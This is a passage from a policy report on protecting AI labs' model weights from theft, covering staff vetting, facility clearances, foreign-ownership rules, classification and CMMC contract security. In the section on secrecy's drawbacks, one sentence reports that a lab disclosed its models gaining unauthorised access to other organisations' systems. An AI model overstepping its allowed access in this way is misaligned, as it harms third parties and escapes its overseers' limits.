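The IFP essay recommends clear procedures for AI staff who notice suspicious activity or receive threats, and suggests that a few key people may eventually need special protection. Labs could voluntarily report suspicious outsiders to one federal contact. Each report would give the name the outsider used, the cover story and the questions asked, so that an analyst could tell whether the same person had approached several labs. The reports should not name the labs' own employees, because a shared list of suspected staff could leave a researcher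 who had done nothing wrong unable to find work at any lab.

### Three ways to vet lab staff

Advice helps employees who want to resist a spy, while vetting is meant to identify people who might not resist or who already work for one. Mitch and colleagues describe three ways the government could do this vetting.

The government could grant full security clearances to researchers in sensitive jobs. DCSA would investigate their backgrounds, as it does for defence workers, and enrol those it cleared in continuous vetting, which checks criminal, financial and terrorism databases for new warning signs. Clearances normally go to people who need classified information for government work, so officials would have to decide that protecting a lab's weights served the national interest even if the lab had no federal contract. Cleared staff could also read classified threat reports.

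Alternatively, DCSA could run selected parts of the investigation, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence services, and give the findings to the lab without issuing a clearance. The lab would then decide whether to hire the person or limit their access. IFP proposes that CISA and DCSA jointly develop such screening, with exceptions to employment law where necessary. It cites nuclear regulation as a precedent, under which American plants must check workers' backgrounds before letting them move unescorted through sensitive areas.

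In the lightest form of vetting, labs would submit names to a federal agency, which would check them against security databases and report a pass or fail for each category of concern, such as terrorism or ties to a foreign intelligence service. DHS, the Justice Department or a new agency could run the checks.

| Method | Legal basis | Foreign nationals | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full clearance | The existing clearance system, extended to work outside federal contracts | Excluded, because clearances require US citizenship | Probably the longest, because applicants would join DCSA's queue |
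| Background investigation without a clearance | New legal authority and procedures for DCSA | Possibly included | Long at first while DCSA builds the programme, then shorter if the checks are narrow |
| Pass-or-fail screening | Probably a new law, since the programmes for ports and chemical plants do not cover labs | Can be included | Probably the shortest, because most of the work is database matching |

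DCSA already has what Mitch and colleagues call a substantial backlog of investigations. They cite a May 2025 Federal News Network headline that put the backlog down 24 per cent, but waits could still be too long for labs, which hire quickly and compete for the same few researchers. An applicant with several offers is unlikely to wait months for an investigation. Lab staff would also compete for DCSA's time with soldiers, civil servants and contractors who cannot start work without a clearance.

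Labs could shorten the wait by requiring investigations for particular duties instead of for employment. A new researcher could start on ordinary projects and get access to the weights only after the checks were complete. Researchers often move between labs, so the government could let a recent investigation count at the next employer. This pooling would save money because labs would not each pay to investigate the same person.

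### Evidence from chemical plants and ports

The closest American precedent for pass-or-fail screening was part of the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), a programme for plants whose chemicals terrorists might steal or release. The plants had to screen employees and visitors against the federal terrorist watchlist. According to Mitch and colleagues, the programme identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism who had sought access to chemical facilities. Employers could not have found these people themselves because they cannot search the watchlist.

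Ten is a small number for a national programme, although stopping even one attack on a chemical plant would be valuable. The links were only suspected, and the number does not include anyone the screening deterred from applying. The figure comes from a 2023 article on the consequences of letting the programme expire, written by a CISA official who had reason to present the results favourably. Congress had let the legal authority lapse that summer, and plants lost access to the screening. A scheme for labs that depended on a temporary law could end the same way.

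The Transportation Worker Identification Credential covers workers who need unescorted access to secure areas of American ports. The Transportation Security Administration checks their identity, criminal history and possible links to terrorism before issuing the card. Citizens, permanent residents and some other immigrants can apply. Through this programme, the federal government already screens a large private workforce that includes foreign workers and whose jobs don't involve classified information.

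Neither programme is mainly a screen for spies, however. A terrorist watchlist contains people the authorities already suspect, whereas a competent intelligence service will choose someone with no record. The screening would be more useful against applicants using false identities, a threat Anthropic reports facing. It would do little about an employee whom a foreign service recruits two years after they are hired. Mitch and colleagues add that many vetting processes could miss insiders who are careless or simply want money.

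The OpenAI case shows the limits of vetting, whatever the court decides. Alfozan had lived in the United States for 15 years, studied at MIT, worked at Meta for five years and held permanent residence. OpenAI hired him in July 2025. He would not have been eligible for a full clearance, and nothing in the published record suggests that he would have failed a database check. Continuous vetting covers financial and criminal records, so it would not have revealed questions to a chatbot or repeated visits to a restricted part of the office, which an employer is better placed to notice.

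### False matches and foreign researchers

Spies are so rare that screening for them produces mostly false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that six labs screen 6,000 people and that six of them are foreign agents. If the check catches half of the agents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else, it flags three agents and about 60 innocent people, or roughly 20 innocent people for every agent found. A lab that rejected everyone it flagged would do a great deal of harm for a modest gain in security.

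Those errors would affect some applicants more than others. Names transliterated from Arabic or Chinese may have several spellings, which makes mistaken matches more likely, and people with family abroad have more foreign contacts for an investigator to question. A bare "fail" is also hard to challenge, because neither the applicant nor the lab knows the reason. A fuller investigation costs more but gives the lab findings to assess. Under any of these methods, applicants should be able to correct mistakes, and the lab should investigate a match further before refusing someone a job.

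American law also limits how labs can vet staff on their own. Under federal and California law, OpenAI cannot refuse to employ people because of their nationality, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). Federal law allows a citizenship requirement where another law or a government contract demands one, so a clearance requirement could let labs limit particular jobs to citizens. California also prohibits employers from asking about criminal history on an initial job application. A lab that wanted earlier or broader checks would need an exception from the legislature.

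Excluding foreign nationals would hurt the labs as well as the people excluded. Mint reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all employ large numbers of them, and that China supplies much of the world's top AI talent. Several Trump administration officials see employing Chinese nationals at AI companies as a security weakness, but policy researchers cited in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser warn that barring foreign talent could significantly slow American progress in AI. Some of those excluded would probably take their skills to a competitor abroad.

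Citizenship is also a poor guide to loyalty. Abouammo was an American citizen when he sold information to Saudi Arabia. Foreign governments can pressure citizens who have relatives abroad, and they can offer money to anyone. A rule against foreign staff would miss these people and might make others less willing to report an approach from their home country, for fear of losing their jobs.

A citizens-only rule is much less disruptive when fewer people can reach the weights. In a lab where 200 engineers open the weight files and 80 of them are foreign nationals, the rule would remove 40 per cent of the team from that work. If approved programs read the files instead and only 20 people could authorise exceptions, the rule would move eight people to other duties, assuming the same share were foreign nationals, and everyone else could continue their research. The lab would also have 20 people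 to investigate instead of 200, so it could afford to investigate each one thoroughly and repeat the investigation every few years.

The government would then need to keep fewer sensitive files. Background investigations record debts, family ties and personal problems, which a foreign intelligence service can use to choose whom to recruit. Hackers stole millions of these records from the federal government in a breach discovered in 2015.

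## Facility clearances for companies that hold secrets

A facility clearance is an official finding that a company may hold classified information. Unlike vetting, which deals with one person at a time, it covers the whole company, including its owners, managers, rooms and computers. The United States grants these clearances through the National Industrial Security Program (NISP), which an executive order created in 1993 to replace separate schemes at different agencies. DCSA runs the program for the Pentagon and 35 other agencies and covers an estimated 90 to 95 per cent of classified federal contracts. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), an audit of that work, reports more than 12,500 cleared facilities.

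The facility clearance programme is an obvious model for AI labs because it already puts thousands of private companies under government security rules. But it protects the government's secrets, whereas a lab's weights are normally unclassified and belong to the lab.

### How a company gets a clearance

A company cannot apply for a clearance by itself. Under the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (eCFR, 2020; 32 CFR Part 117), a federal agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it. The sponsor must need the company to see classified information for a contract or bid. A lab that only wanted inspectors to check its security could not join the programme.

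DHS can clear companies under a separate programme for sharing secrets with critical infrastructure. If it chose to include labs, they might get classified threat reports without a defence contract. A joint venture can also hold a clearance if it is a separate legal entity and has a sponsor. Six labs could therefore own a shared monitoring centre that received secret warnings in one secure room, instead of each building one.

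The sponsored company must be organised under American law, have its premises in the United States or its territories, and have a record of honest dealing. It fills in a form on its foreign interests, such as shareholders, loans and income from abroad. It also names three officials: a senior manager responsible for the facility, a security officer who directs its protection, and an insider threat official who runs a programme to spot dishonest or careless insiders. One person can hold more than one post. All three need personal clearances at the company's level, and the security officer and insider threat official must be American citizens.

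DCSA also reviews major shareholders, directors and other executives who can influence the company. It either requires them to get clearances or lets the board pass a resolution excluding them from classified information. The board can exclude people only if their positions would not let them harm the classified work, so a lab could exclude a passive investor much more easily than its chief executive.

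The officials' personal clearances probably take most of the time. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) reports that in the first quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, the fastest 90 per cent of industry cases took an average of 227 days for a Top Secret clearance and 156 for a Secret one. DCSA later gave an average of 243 days for Top Secret, but ClearanceJobs warns that this covers all cases, so the two Top Secret figures aren't directly comparable. DCSA can grant the company an interim clearance during the investigations. Without one, a lab that starts with no clearances can expect to wait most of a year for a Top Secret clearance.

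Other employees can start their investigations at the same time, but only if they need access to secrets for the contract. The rules forbid companies from building up a reserve of cleared staff, so a lab could not clear 200 engineers as a precaution.

The government spent $163.2 million on industrial security in the 2025 fiscal year, or about $13,000 for each cleared facility. Some of that money went into developing a new computer system for the programme. Companies pay for their own security staff, rooms and equipment, although defence contractors can often recover part of the cost through their contract prices. A lab with mostly private customers would bear more of the cost itself.

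### Secure rooms, computers and inspections

A clearance lets a company's staff see secrets, but the company needs separate approval from DCSA to store them. Roughly 8,000 cleared facilities keep nothing classified on site, and their staff read secrets at government offices or other contractors' premises.

Papers can go into an approved safe. Material that is too large for a safe, or that people must use around the clock, needs a "closed area", a space that meets the government's standard. A lab's weight servers would need one if the weights were classified, because running servers can't be locked in a safe. Reports that could reveal intelligence sources and methods must stay in a SCIF, a secure room that follows rules from the Director of National Intelligence. A SCIF is insulated against eavesdropping, and visitors leave their phones outside. Such a ban would make it harder to plant a device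 like the recorder found at OpenAI, though an employee could still smuggle one in.

A computer system that processes secrets needs its own approval. The company appoints a manager for the system and documents its controls, and DCSA specialists check the documents before anyone may use it. The agency oversees about 5,500 such systems.

A cleared company must report possible spying and suspicious contacts, and must tell DCSA about lost secrets and changes in its owners or key managers. If hackers get into a classified system at a defence contractor, the company must report it immediately and supply a sample of any malicious software it has isolated. On request, it must also let Pentagon staff examine its equipment to find out whether military information left the network.

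DCSA should generally inspect a company every 12 or 18 months. It usually gives notice but may arrive unannounced, and its staff can examine every area under the company's control. The company also inspects itself at least once a year, and its senior manager certifies the result in writing. After each DCSA inspection, the agency rates the company on a scale from superior to unsatisfactory and sets deadlines for fixing problems.

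If a company falls short, DCSA can invalidate its clearance, which stops it from winning new classified contracts. Existing work may continue if the customer agrees. DCSA can also revoke the clearance, and the company must then return or dispose of all the classified material it holds. Revocation could close a firm that depends on defence work, but a lab that earns most of its money from private customers could carry on, with its weights still on its own servers.

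### How foreign owners keep their shares

Many cleared companies have foreign shareholders. Under the rules, a company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) if a foreign interest has the power to influence it in a way that could expose secrets or harm classified work. DCSA considers the size of the stake, the sensitivity of the information, whether a foreign government is behind the investor, and whether that government has a record of spying on the United States.

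Influence can also come from a loan or a large foreign customer. In that case DCSA may ask the company to change the loan, reduce its reliance on foreign income or show that it could survive without the foreign partner. For shareholdings, the rules list several measures, of which these are the main ones:

| Measure | When it may be enough | What the foreign owner keeps | What the company must do |
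|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The owner has too few votes to elect a director and no other right to a seat | Its shares and votes | Name the owner, certify that it can't reach secrets, and repeat the certification yearly |
| Security control agreement | The owner has a right to a board seat but does not control the company | Its seat and votes | Add at least one cleared American outside director |
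| Special security agreement | The owner effectively controls the company | Board seats, but no majority | Follow detailed security measures, and get a special finding before seeing the most sensitive secrets |
| Proxy agreement | The owner effectively controls the company | Its financial interest and a say over events such as a sale or bankruptcy | Let cleared Americans with no ties to the owner cast its votes |

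A voting trust works much like a proxy agreement, except that the owner also transfers legal title to the shares. Under all of these arrangements except the board resolution, the company must set up a security committee of its board, separate its networks from the foreign owner's, and meet with DCSA every year. It generally cannot share an address with the owner.

A special security agreement leaves the owner with more power than a proxy agreement does, but it puts more limits on what the company can receive. Because the owner still has a voice on the board, the government can give the company Top Secret information, communications codes or certain other sensitive material only if it finds that doing so is in the national interest. A company under a proxy agreement needs no such finding because its owner has given up day-to-day influence.

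### A lab with a sovereign fund behind it

Suppose an American lab wants to work on a Secret project for the Pentagon. A foreign government's investment fund holds 8 per cent of the lab's voting shares and can appoint one director. The lab has an office abroad, and 400 of its 1,000 researchers are foreign nationals.

The fund's board seat would probably lead to a security control agreement. The lab would appoint an outside director who was an American citizen, held a clearance and had no earlier connection with the lab or the fund. The fund's director could still vote on prices and hiring but could not see classified work. If the fund gave up the seat, a board resolution might be enough, so the lab has a reason to settle the question of the seat before it accepts the money. The lab would also have to disclose any large contract with the fund's home country, such as a deal to build data centres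 there, because the income could also give that country influence.

The foreign researchers could keep their jobs. The lab would have to write a technology control plan, with distinctive badges, escorts and separate work areas, to keep them away from the Secret project. DCSA can let a foreign citizen see some classified information if the person has rare skills that a contract urgently needs and no suitable American is readily available. This permission never covers Top Secret or intelligence information, and officials must have approved the information for release to the person's country.

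The overseas office could continue its commercial work but could not get a facility clearance, because the rules limit clearances to companies in the United States and its territories. The lab would therefore keep the project's staff and computers in the United States.

A lab would have more to report with each new funding round. It must report any talks that could reasonably lead to foreign control, and any material change in foreign influence. The *NISPPAC Public Meeting Report* (2026) from ISOO, the federal office that oversees the programme's policy, records that industry asked for more than the current 30 days to report such changes. Industry representatives told GAO that DCSA's system accepts only one change at a time and can take a year to approve it. If each approval took a year, a lab that changed its ownership every six months would fall further and further behind.

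The simplest solution would be to put the Pentagon project in a small subsidiary with its own staff, rooms and board, but the clearance would not then cover the servers that hold the parent's weights. DCSA reviews parents and subsidiaries separately and accepts physical or organisational separation as one way to limit foreign influence, so the parent could keep its investors and researchers much as before. Protecting the parent's weights would require applying the limits on foreign owners and staff to the lab's main business.

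### What three decades of inspections have achieved

DCSA completed 4,634 inspections in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 2,775 in 2022, when the pandemic was still slowing the work. At the 2025 pace, a cleared facility would be inspected every 2.7 years on average, about twice the interval in the Pentagon's guideline. In 2023 the agency finished only around a third of the inspections it was supposed to make. In 2025 it had 479 people working on industrial security, of whom 329 worked in the field, or one for every 38 facilities.

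Long gaps between inspections let faults accumulate. DCSA officials told GAO that they find 1.5 to 2.5 times as many weaknesses for every year that an inspection is late. This estimate comes from an agency that was asking for more staff, but DCSA employees in 10 of the 12 discussion groups that GAO convened also said that long delays raise the risk.

Of the 1,032 weaknesses found by inspectors and still open in September 2025, 71 per cent concerned management (procedures, training, decisions about who may see secrets, or reporting) and only 11 per cent concerned the security of information systems. This could mean that the companies run their classified computers well, or that inspectors find a missing training record more easily than a subtle flaw in a network. An AI lab would need inspectors who could find both kinds of weakness.

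Insider threat programmes are weak at many companies. One DCSA employee recalled asking a five-person firm about its programme and being told, "Well, we look at each other and that's it".

The record on reporting is more encouraging. DCSA documented 815 security violations open at some point in 2025, and contractors reported most of them. The typical case was a "spill", in which classified information ended up on an unclassified computer. The violations that DCSA closed took 67 days on average. A lab has no equivalent duty to tell an outsider when someone copies weights to the wrong machine, and such small errors could show where a thief might get in. However, the number of violations, like the number of suspicious contacts, cannot measure security.

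Cleared companies have suffered serious losses. In 2013 Edward Snowden, who worked for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, copied many secret NSA documents and gave some to journalists. He had a clearance and valid access. In 2009 a federal judge convicted Dongfan Chung, a former Boeing engineer, of economic espionage for China. Chung had also held a clearance, but the case concerned trade secrets about the Space Shuttle and a rocket. In 2016 a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, pleaded guilty to conspiring to hack American defence contractors for data on military aircraft.

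Chung's case is the most useful comparison for AI labs. He took valuable commercial information from a company that was subject to the government's security rules. Those rules were written to protect the government's secrets, and a company that protects those well may protect its own property no better than its competitors do.

Nobody knows how many thefts the programme has prevented. A spy who gives up leaves no record, and an undetected theft looks the same as no theft. There is no fair comparison group, because a company generally cannot hold secrets without a clearance. GAO writes that foreign entities try to obtain classified information and technology from industry thousands of times a year, but that figure does not show how many attempts would have succeeded against a less protected company.

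The lack of results has made it harder to justify more funding for DCSA. In 2023 the agency asked the Pentagon for several levels of extra funding, the highest of which would have added 230 inspectors and 164 computer security specialists. By September 2025 the responsible office had adopted none of them, saying that it lacked data or requirements to justify further action. A DCSA centre also oversees some 5,000 lower-risk facilities remotely. Its officials said that they could count things such as monitoring alerts but found it difficult to measure outcomes. Employees in all 12 discussion groups criticised the centre, mostly for having too few staff and doing little to reduce risk. A programme for labs should decide at the start what it will measure, perhaps how often covert testers reach a dummy weights file.

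### Classified work that labs already do

There is no public list of cleared companies, and the rules forbid a company to use its clearance in advertising, so outsiders have to infer clearances from job advertisements and contracts. Amazon, Microsoft and Google must have clearances because they run cloud services for classified government data. Those clearances cover the government work, so they reveal little about how Google protects the weights of its commercial models.

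The younger labs' clearance status is less clear. In November 2024 Anthropic and the software company Palantir announced that government users would be able to run Claude in a Palantir system hosted on Amazon's servers and approved for Secret information. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would put one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. That July the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

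None of these announcements proves that a lab has its own facility clearance, because a cleared partner or a government laboratory can run the model on its own secure system while the lab supplies the weights and advice. But the lab would need cleared staff to repair a model that was working with secrets, so some of its employees probably have clearances. The copy on the classified system may be much better protected than the lab's original, in which case a thief would do better to attack the original.

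### Three ways to cover the weights

The government could classify some weights. Executive Order 13526, which governs most classification, allows this only for information that the government owns, controls or produced, or that someone produced for it. An official must also conclude that disclosure could damage national security. Weights that a lab trained with private money for private customers would normally not meet the first requirement, however dangerous the model was.

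Model weights made for the government could qualify as classified. If a lab trained a model further on classified documents, the new weights might reproduce parts of them, so the lab would have to treat the weights as classified. The National Industrial Security Program (NISP) covers secrets that contractors develop as well as those they receive, so it would apply to these weights without a new law. A lab could also let an agency control who has access to its commercial weights, which might make those weights eligible for classification. Few labs would agree to that without substantial payment.

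Classification would suit a model the lab never sold, but it fits a commercial product badly. Every computer that ran the model, including those in cloud providers' data centres, would need government approval as a classified system. Customers might not need clearances, because they do not see the weights, but officials would have to decide whether the model's answers revealed anything secret. The Chinese distillation campaigns show that answers can reveal a good deal to someone who collects billions of tokens of them.

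The government could also leave the weights unclassified and require their protection by contract. An agency that bought a model could require the lab to guard every copy of the weights as strictly as a Secret document and to let inspectors check. The NISP does not cover unclassified information, so the agency would need a separate standard and perhaps separate inspectors. The Pentagon already protects unclassified defence data this way.

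Mitch and colleagues describe a version of this for AI, in which developers would need authorisation before federal agencies could use their models. They rate it medium on security, likely compliance and burden on industry. If complying cost more than the contracts were worth, a lab could stop selling to the government and secure its weights however it liked.

Congress could instead pass a law that applies to all labs with sufficiently dangerous models. The Atomic Energy Act is a precedent for secrecy without government ownership, because the government has long read it as covering information about nuclear weapons design even when a private person works it out. Courts have rarely tested that reading. In 1979 the government obtained a court order stopping *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere.

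A law could also require protection without making anything secret. In the version that Mitch and colleagues outline, a new institute in the Commerce Department would sort developers by risk, approve their security plans and inspect them. The law would cover labs with no federal contracts and could apply the NISP's more useful features, such as inspections and compulsory reporting, to weights. Passing it could be difficult, since Congress has struggled to renew even the 2015 information-sharing act for more than a few months at a time.

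### The case for military-grade rules

In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, makes the fullest argument for treating the most capable models as state secrets. He argues that rival intelligence services already target labs and that a company cannot be expected to defeat a state. He thinks prosecutions do not solve the problem because they begin after the spy has got in. He also rejects a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that labs disclose their safety tests and plans, because he considers it too weak to stop espionage.

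Arnold would leave low-risk models almost unregulated. Developers of intermediate models would face safety evaluations and disclosure rules, and the government would enforce secrecy for especially sensitive assets such as weights. For high-risk models, he wants data centres that the government audits, staff with federal clearances, and a new classification system for both the models and the methods of building them. The government would share the cost by investing in security, which could make the rules more attractive to the labs.

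Some of his evidence is hard to check. He relies on a 2025 report in which Gladstone AI, a consultancy, said that Chinese intelligence probably already had access to important intellectual property at labs, including weights. No public evidence confirms this. The report also describes an attack that worked out the structure of a small model from the electricity its hardware used. This supports his case for special buildings, because ordinary office security does nothing about such signals. In 2026 Anthropic admitted that its defences were not sufficient against advanced state hackers, which supports his general point better than the consultancy's estimate does.

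His comparison with nuclear plants has limits. AI labs let millions of people use their models over the internet, and nuclear plants have no equivalent. Plant operators can also weigh their uranium to see whether any is missing, but a similar check would not reveal stolen weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place.

Arnold would set the tiers by what a model can do, such as planning strategically or making decisions on its own. A lab learns much of this only by testing the model during or after training, when the weights are already on its machines. It would therefore have to use a secure data centre from the start for any model that might turn out to be high-risk. Arnold says that such data centres take years to build, while models advance in months, so a law that demanded them at once could stop the most advanced training in the United States. He sees the long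 construction time as a reason to start now.

Secrecy also has drawbacks, and Arnold has written books on the harms of excessive government secrecy. If the models were classified, outside researchers would need clearances to examine them closely. Anthropic disclosed its models' unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, but a lab with classified models might have to ask permission to publish such failures. An employee who took a safety concern to a newspaper could be prosecuted. Cleared companies must tell staff about federal hotlines for reporting security problems, but complaints to those hotlines go to the same government that keeps the secret.

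Recruitment is probably the hardest problem. In the hypothetical lab above, a rule that only cleared staff could work on the main model would exclude nearly all of its 400 foreign researchers. Classifying the methods, as Arnold proposes, would do more harm than classifying the weights file, because nearly every researcher uses the methods and few need to open the file.

Labs could reduce these burdens by putting the weights in a separate American subsidiary with cleared managers, closed areas and no foreign directors, as companies with foreign owners do with government projects. Researchers at the parent company would submit experiments to the subsidiary's computers and get back the results, but could not copy the weights. Foreign researchers could then continue most of their work. The subsidiary would not be small, because it would have to control every machine that trained the models or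 ran them for customers, including those that cloud providers own.

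## Security standards enforced through contracts and audits

Facility clearances protect classified information, but military suppliers also hold engineering drawings, test data and other sensitive material that is not classified. The US government calls this material controlled unclassified information (CUI), and the Pentagon protects it by writing security requirements into its contracts. Model weights are also valuable unclassified data held by private companies, so the Pentagon's experience suggests what contracts and audits could achieve at AI labs.

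### A clause that relied on suppliers' word

The main clause is 252.204-7012 in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's purchasing rules. It requires contractors that hold CUI to report cyber incidents and to follow a standard from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The standard has 110 requirements, on matters such as staff training and two-factor login. The rules date from 2016, and contractors had until the end of 2017 to comply.

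For years the Pentagon mostly accepted contractors' own statements that they complied. GAO cites a 2019 finding by the department's inspector general that companies did not consistently meet the requirements. CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* (2026) reports that the inspector general reviewed ten research contractors in 2022 and found all ten in violation. A contractor can fail by missing a few of the 110 requirements. The sample is also small, but if even a quarter of such contractors had complied fully, a random sample of ten would have had only about a 6 per cent chance of including no compliant firm.

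False statements about security can be expensive for contractors. On 3 November 2026 the Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with the aerospace contractors ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that bill the government dishonestly. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the department alleged that they lacked required security plans, kept defence data with a cloud provider that had not met the required standard, and submitted inaccurate assessments. It did not allege a breach. The settlement came almost nine years after the alleged failures began, and data could have been stolen in that time.

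### Three levels of certification

In the defence authorisation act for 2020, Congress told the Pentagon to develop a consistent way of improving its suppliers' security. The result was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which mainly checks whether companies follow rules that already apply to them. Suppliers complained that the first version was costly and complex, so the Pentagon simplified it and issued a final rule in October 2024.

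| Level | Information the company handles | Requirements | Who assesses the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public information about a federal contract | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | The company or, if the CUI is defence-related, an accredited outside firm, every three years |
| 3 | Critical CUI | The same 110, plus 24 aimed at skilled and persistent attackers | Pentagon assessors, every three years |

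Companies at Levels 2 and 3 must also confirm every year that they still comply. An outside assessor examines policies and technical records, interviews employees and tests some of the security measures. Assessment firms must themselves pass a Level 2 assessment by the Pentagon.

The Pentagon planned to introduce CMMC in four phases. Phase 1, which began on 10 November 2025, put it into contracts but let companies assess themselves. Phase 2 would have brought in outside assessors a year later, Phase 3 would have added Level 3 reviews in 2027, and Phase 4 would have extended the programme to all covered contracts in 2028.

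Only Phase 1 is in force. On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended Phase 2 and the later milestones and set up a task force to review the programme. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2, DOD CIO Says More* reports that a memo of 3 September made the pause binding by ordering contracting officers to remove outside assessments from their requirements. The 110 security requirements still apply. According to the department's chief information officer, the Pentagon now enforces them through self-assessments and selected government-led assessments.

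The task force has since outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), but the pause was still in place in mid-November. The Pentagon again relies mainly on suppliers' own accounts of their security, seven years after announcing CMMC.

### Expensive compliance and scarce assessors

The Pentagon estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. It expected a small company's first outside assessment at Level 2 to cost about $102,000, with about $31,000 going to the assessor and most of the rest to preparation. These figures leave out the cost of meeting the 110 requirements, because contractors should have met them years ago.

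The U.S. Small Business Administration estimates total costs of about $594,000 for a small company that needs an outside assessment and $389,000 for one that can assess itself, so self-assessment cuts the cost by only about a third. Much of the objection to CMMC is therefore to the cost of the security itself. In MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, the head of a five-person company says he was quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, assessment and repairs.

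There were also too few assessors. In December 2025 the programme had 92 authorised assessment firms and 633 certified assessors. Infonaligy's *Only 1,042 of 76,598 Companies Have CMMC Level 2 Certification* (2026) reports that about 1.4 per cent of the companies that needed the certificate had it. Pacific CMMC Intelligence dates the count of 1,042 to February 2026 and includes conditional certificates in it. Both sources serve companies seeking certification and have reason to stress the shortage, but the number of assessors suggests that it was real. If each assessment took a team of three, the 633 assessors would form 211 teams. To assess 76,598 companies every three years, each team would have to finish about 121 a year, or one every two working days.

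The Pentagon could have waived the requirement wherever assessors were unavailable, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could undermine the programme's purpose. The department had not documented how it would deal with a shortage of assessors.

Opinions on the pause partly reflect people's interests. The Cyber AB's *Response to the DoW's Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden RFI* argues that self-assessment has already failed and that nothing can replace outside verification. The Cyber AB accredits the assessors, so it depends on the programme, but the inspector general's findings support its claim that self-assessment has failed. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said in September that "Compliance doesn't equal security", because an assessment describes a company only at one moment. Neither side has shown whether certified companies lose less data than others.

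Some large contractors may keep requiring the standard even if the government does not. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) reports a survey by the assessment firm Redspin in which only 23.3 per cent of prime contractors said they were relaxing the Phase 2 requirements for their subcontractors. Another 39.5 per cent were undecided.

A scheme for AI labs would avoid some of these problems. Small businesses make up about three-quarters of the Pentagon's suppliers, whereas there are few frontier labs and the largest are rich. Six labs would need only a handful of assessors, although those assessors would need rarer skills. The protected material is also easier to identify, because a weights file is a single object with known copies. At a November hearing, small contractors complained that vague labelling forced them to secure whole packages of documents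 when only a small part was sensitive. Similar problems would return if the scheme tried to protect research ideas, or if labs imposed the full standard on every supplier as a precaution, as some prime contractors have done.

### Four elements of a working regime

Mitch and colleagues compared the DFARS clause with other American regimes that push companies to spend more on security than they otherwise would. They give the number of regimes as seven but list eight case studies: chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear plants, cleared contractors, the DFARS clause, cloud services for federal agencies, medical records and payment cards. Their later comparison omits FedRAMP, the cloud programme.

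They found that regimes had more gaps when any of four elements was weak:

| Element | What it provides | An example of weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership and institutional capacity | Legal authority, staff and expertise | The number of investigators for medical-records rules fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, while complaints rose |
| Security requirements | Clear rules on what companies must protect and how | The Department of Homeland Security left its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants unchanged for more than a decade |
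| Compliance verification | Audits, inspections and reports | Some scanners used to check payment-card companies missed known flaws, so insecure companies received certificates |
| Enforcement mechanisms | Penalties, or the loss of a benefit such as a contract | Some electricity companies did not fully follow voluntary standards |

Verification under CMMC was weak because there were too few assessors. The comparison cannot show which regime gives the best security because, according to Mitch and colleagues, there is too little public data on how well the companies under each regime resist attacks. The evidence therefore supports their four elements better as an explanation of why companies follow rules than of why thefts fail.

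The electricity industry shows how voluntary rules can become binding. In 1965 a power failure that began in Ontario left more than 30 million people in Canada and the United States without electricity. Utilities then created the body now called NERC, which wrote voluntary reliability standards that some utilities did not follow. Utilities depend on one another when demand is high, so one that spends too little can endanger the rest. NERC asked for legal power over them, and Congress granted it in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history. The industry still drafts the standards, but the federal government approves them and can penalise companies that break them.

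Labs could follow the same path by drafting standards through the Frontier Model Forum and later asking Congress to make them binding. But that took utilities 40 years and two very visible failures, and a theft of model weights might never become public and so might not push Congress to act. Rules drafted by industry can also fall short. One review found that the grid's cybersecurity rules did not fully cover the best practices of a leading standards organisation.

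A binding regime can also lapse, as happened with CFATS, the chemical-plant programme. It set 18 standards for the results a plant had to achieve and let the plant choose how to achieve them. Congress let the programme's legal authority expire in 2023, although more than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical site. CISA then lost the power to enforce the programme's rules and had not regained it when Mitch and colleagues published their study in 2025. Labs would have reason to postpone expensive work, such as new secure buildings, if the law requiring it might expire before they finished.

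### Three designs for AI developers

Mitch and colleagues used these lessons to outline three possible regimes. A law could create a regulator for developers of high-risk models, federal agencies could refuse to use models from developers without an authorisation, or the industry could certify its own members.

| | Statutory regulator | Authorisation for federal use | Industry certification |
|---|---|---|---|
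| Who must comply | All developers of high-risk general-purpose models | Developers that choose to sell to federal agencies | Developers that choose to join |
| Who runs it | A new institute in the Commerce Department | The General Services Administration, by extending FedRAMP | An industry consortium |
| How it checks | Inspections, audits, government attack tests, incident reports and quarterly risk reports | Outside audits, regular scans and incident reports | Outside audits, regular scans and incident reports |
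| Penalties | Repair plans, rising fines, suspension of operations and public disclosure | Repair plans, and suspension or loss of authorisation | Repair plans, suspension or loss of the certificate, and public disclosure |
| Security achieved | High | Medium | Medium-low |
| Likelihood of compliance | High | Medium | Medium-low |
| Success in limiting the burden | Low | Medium | High |

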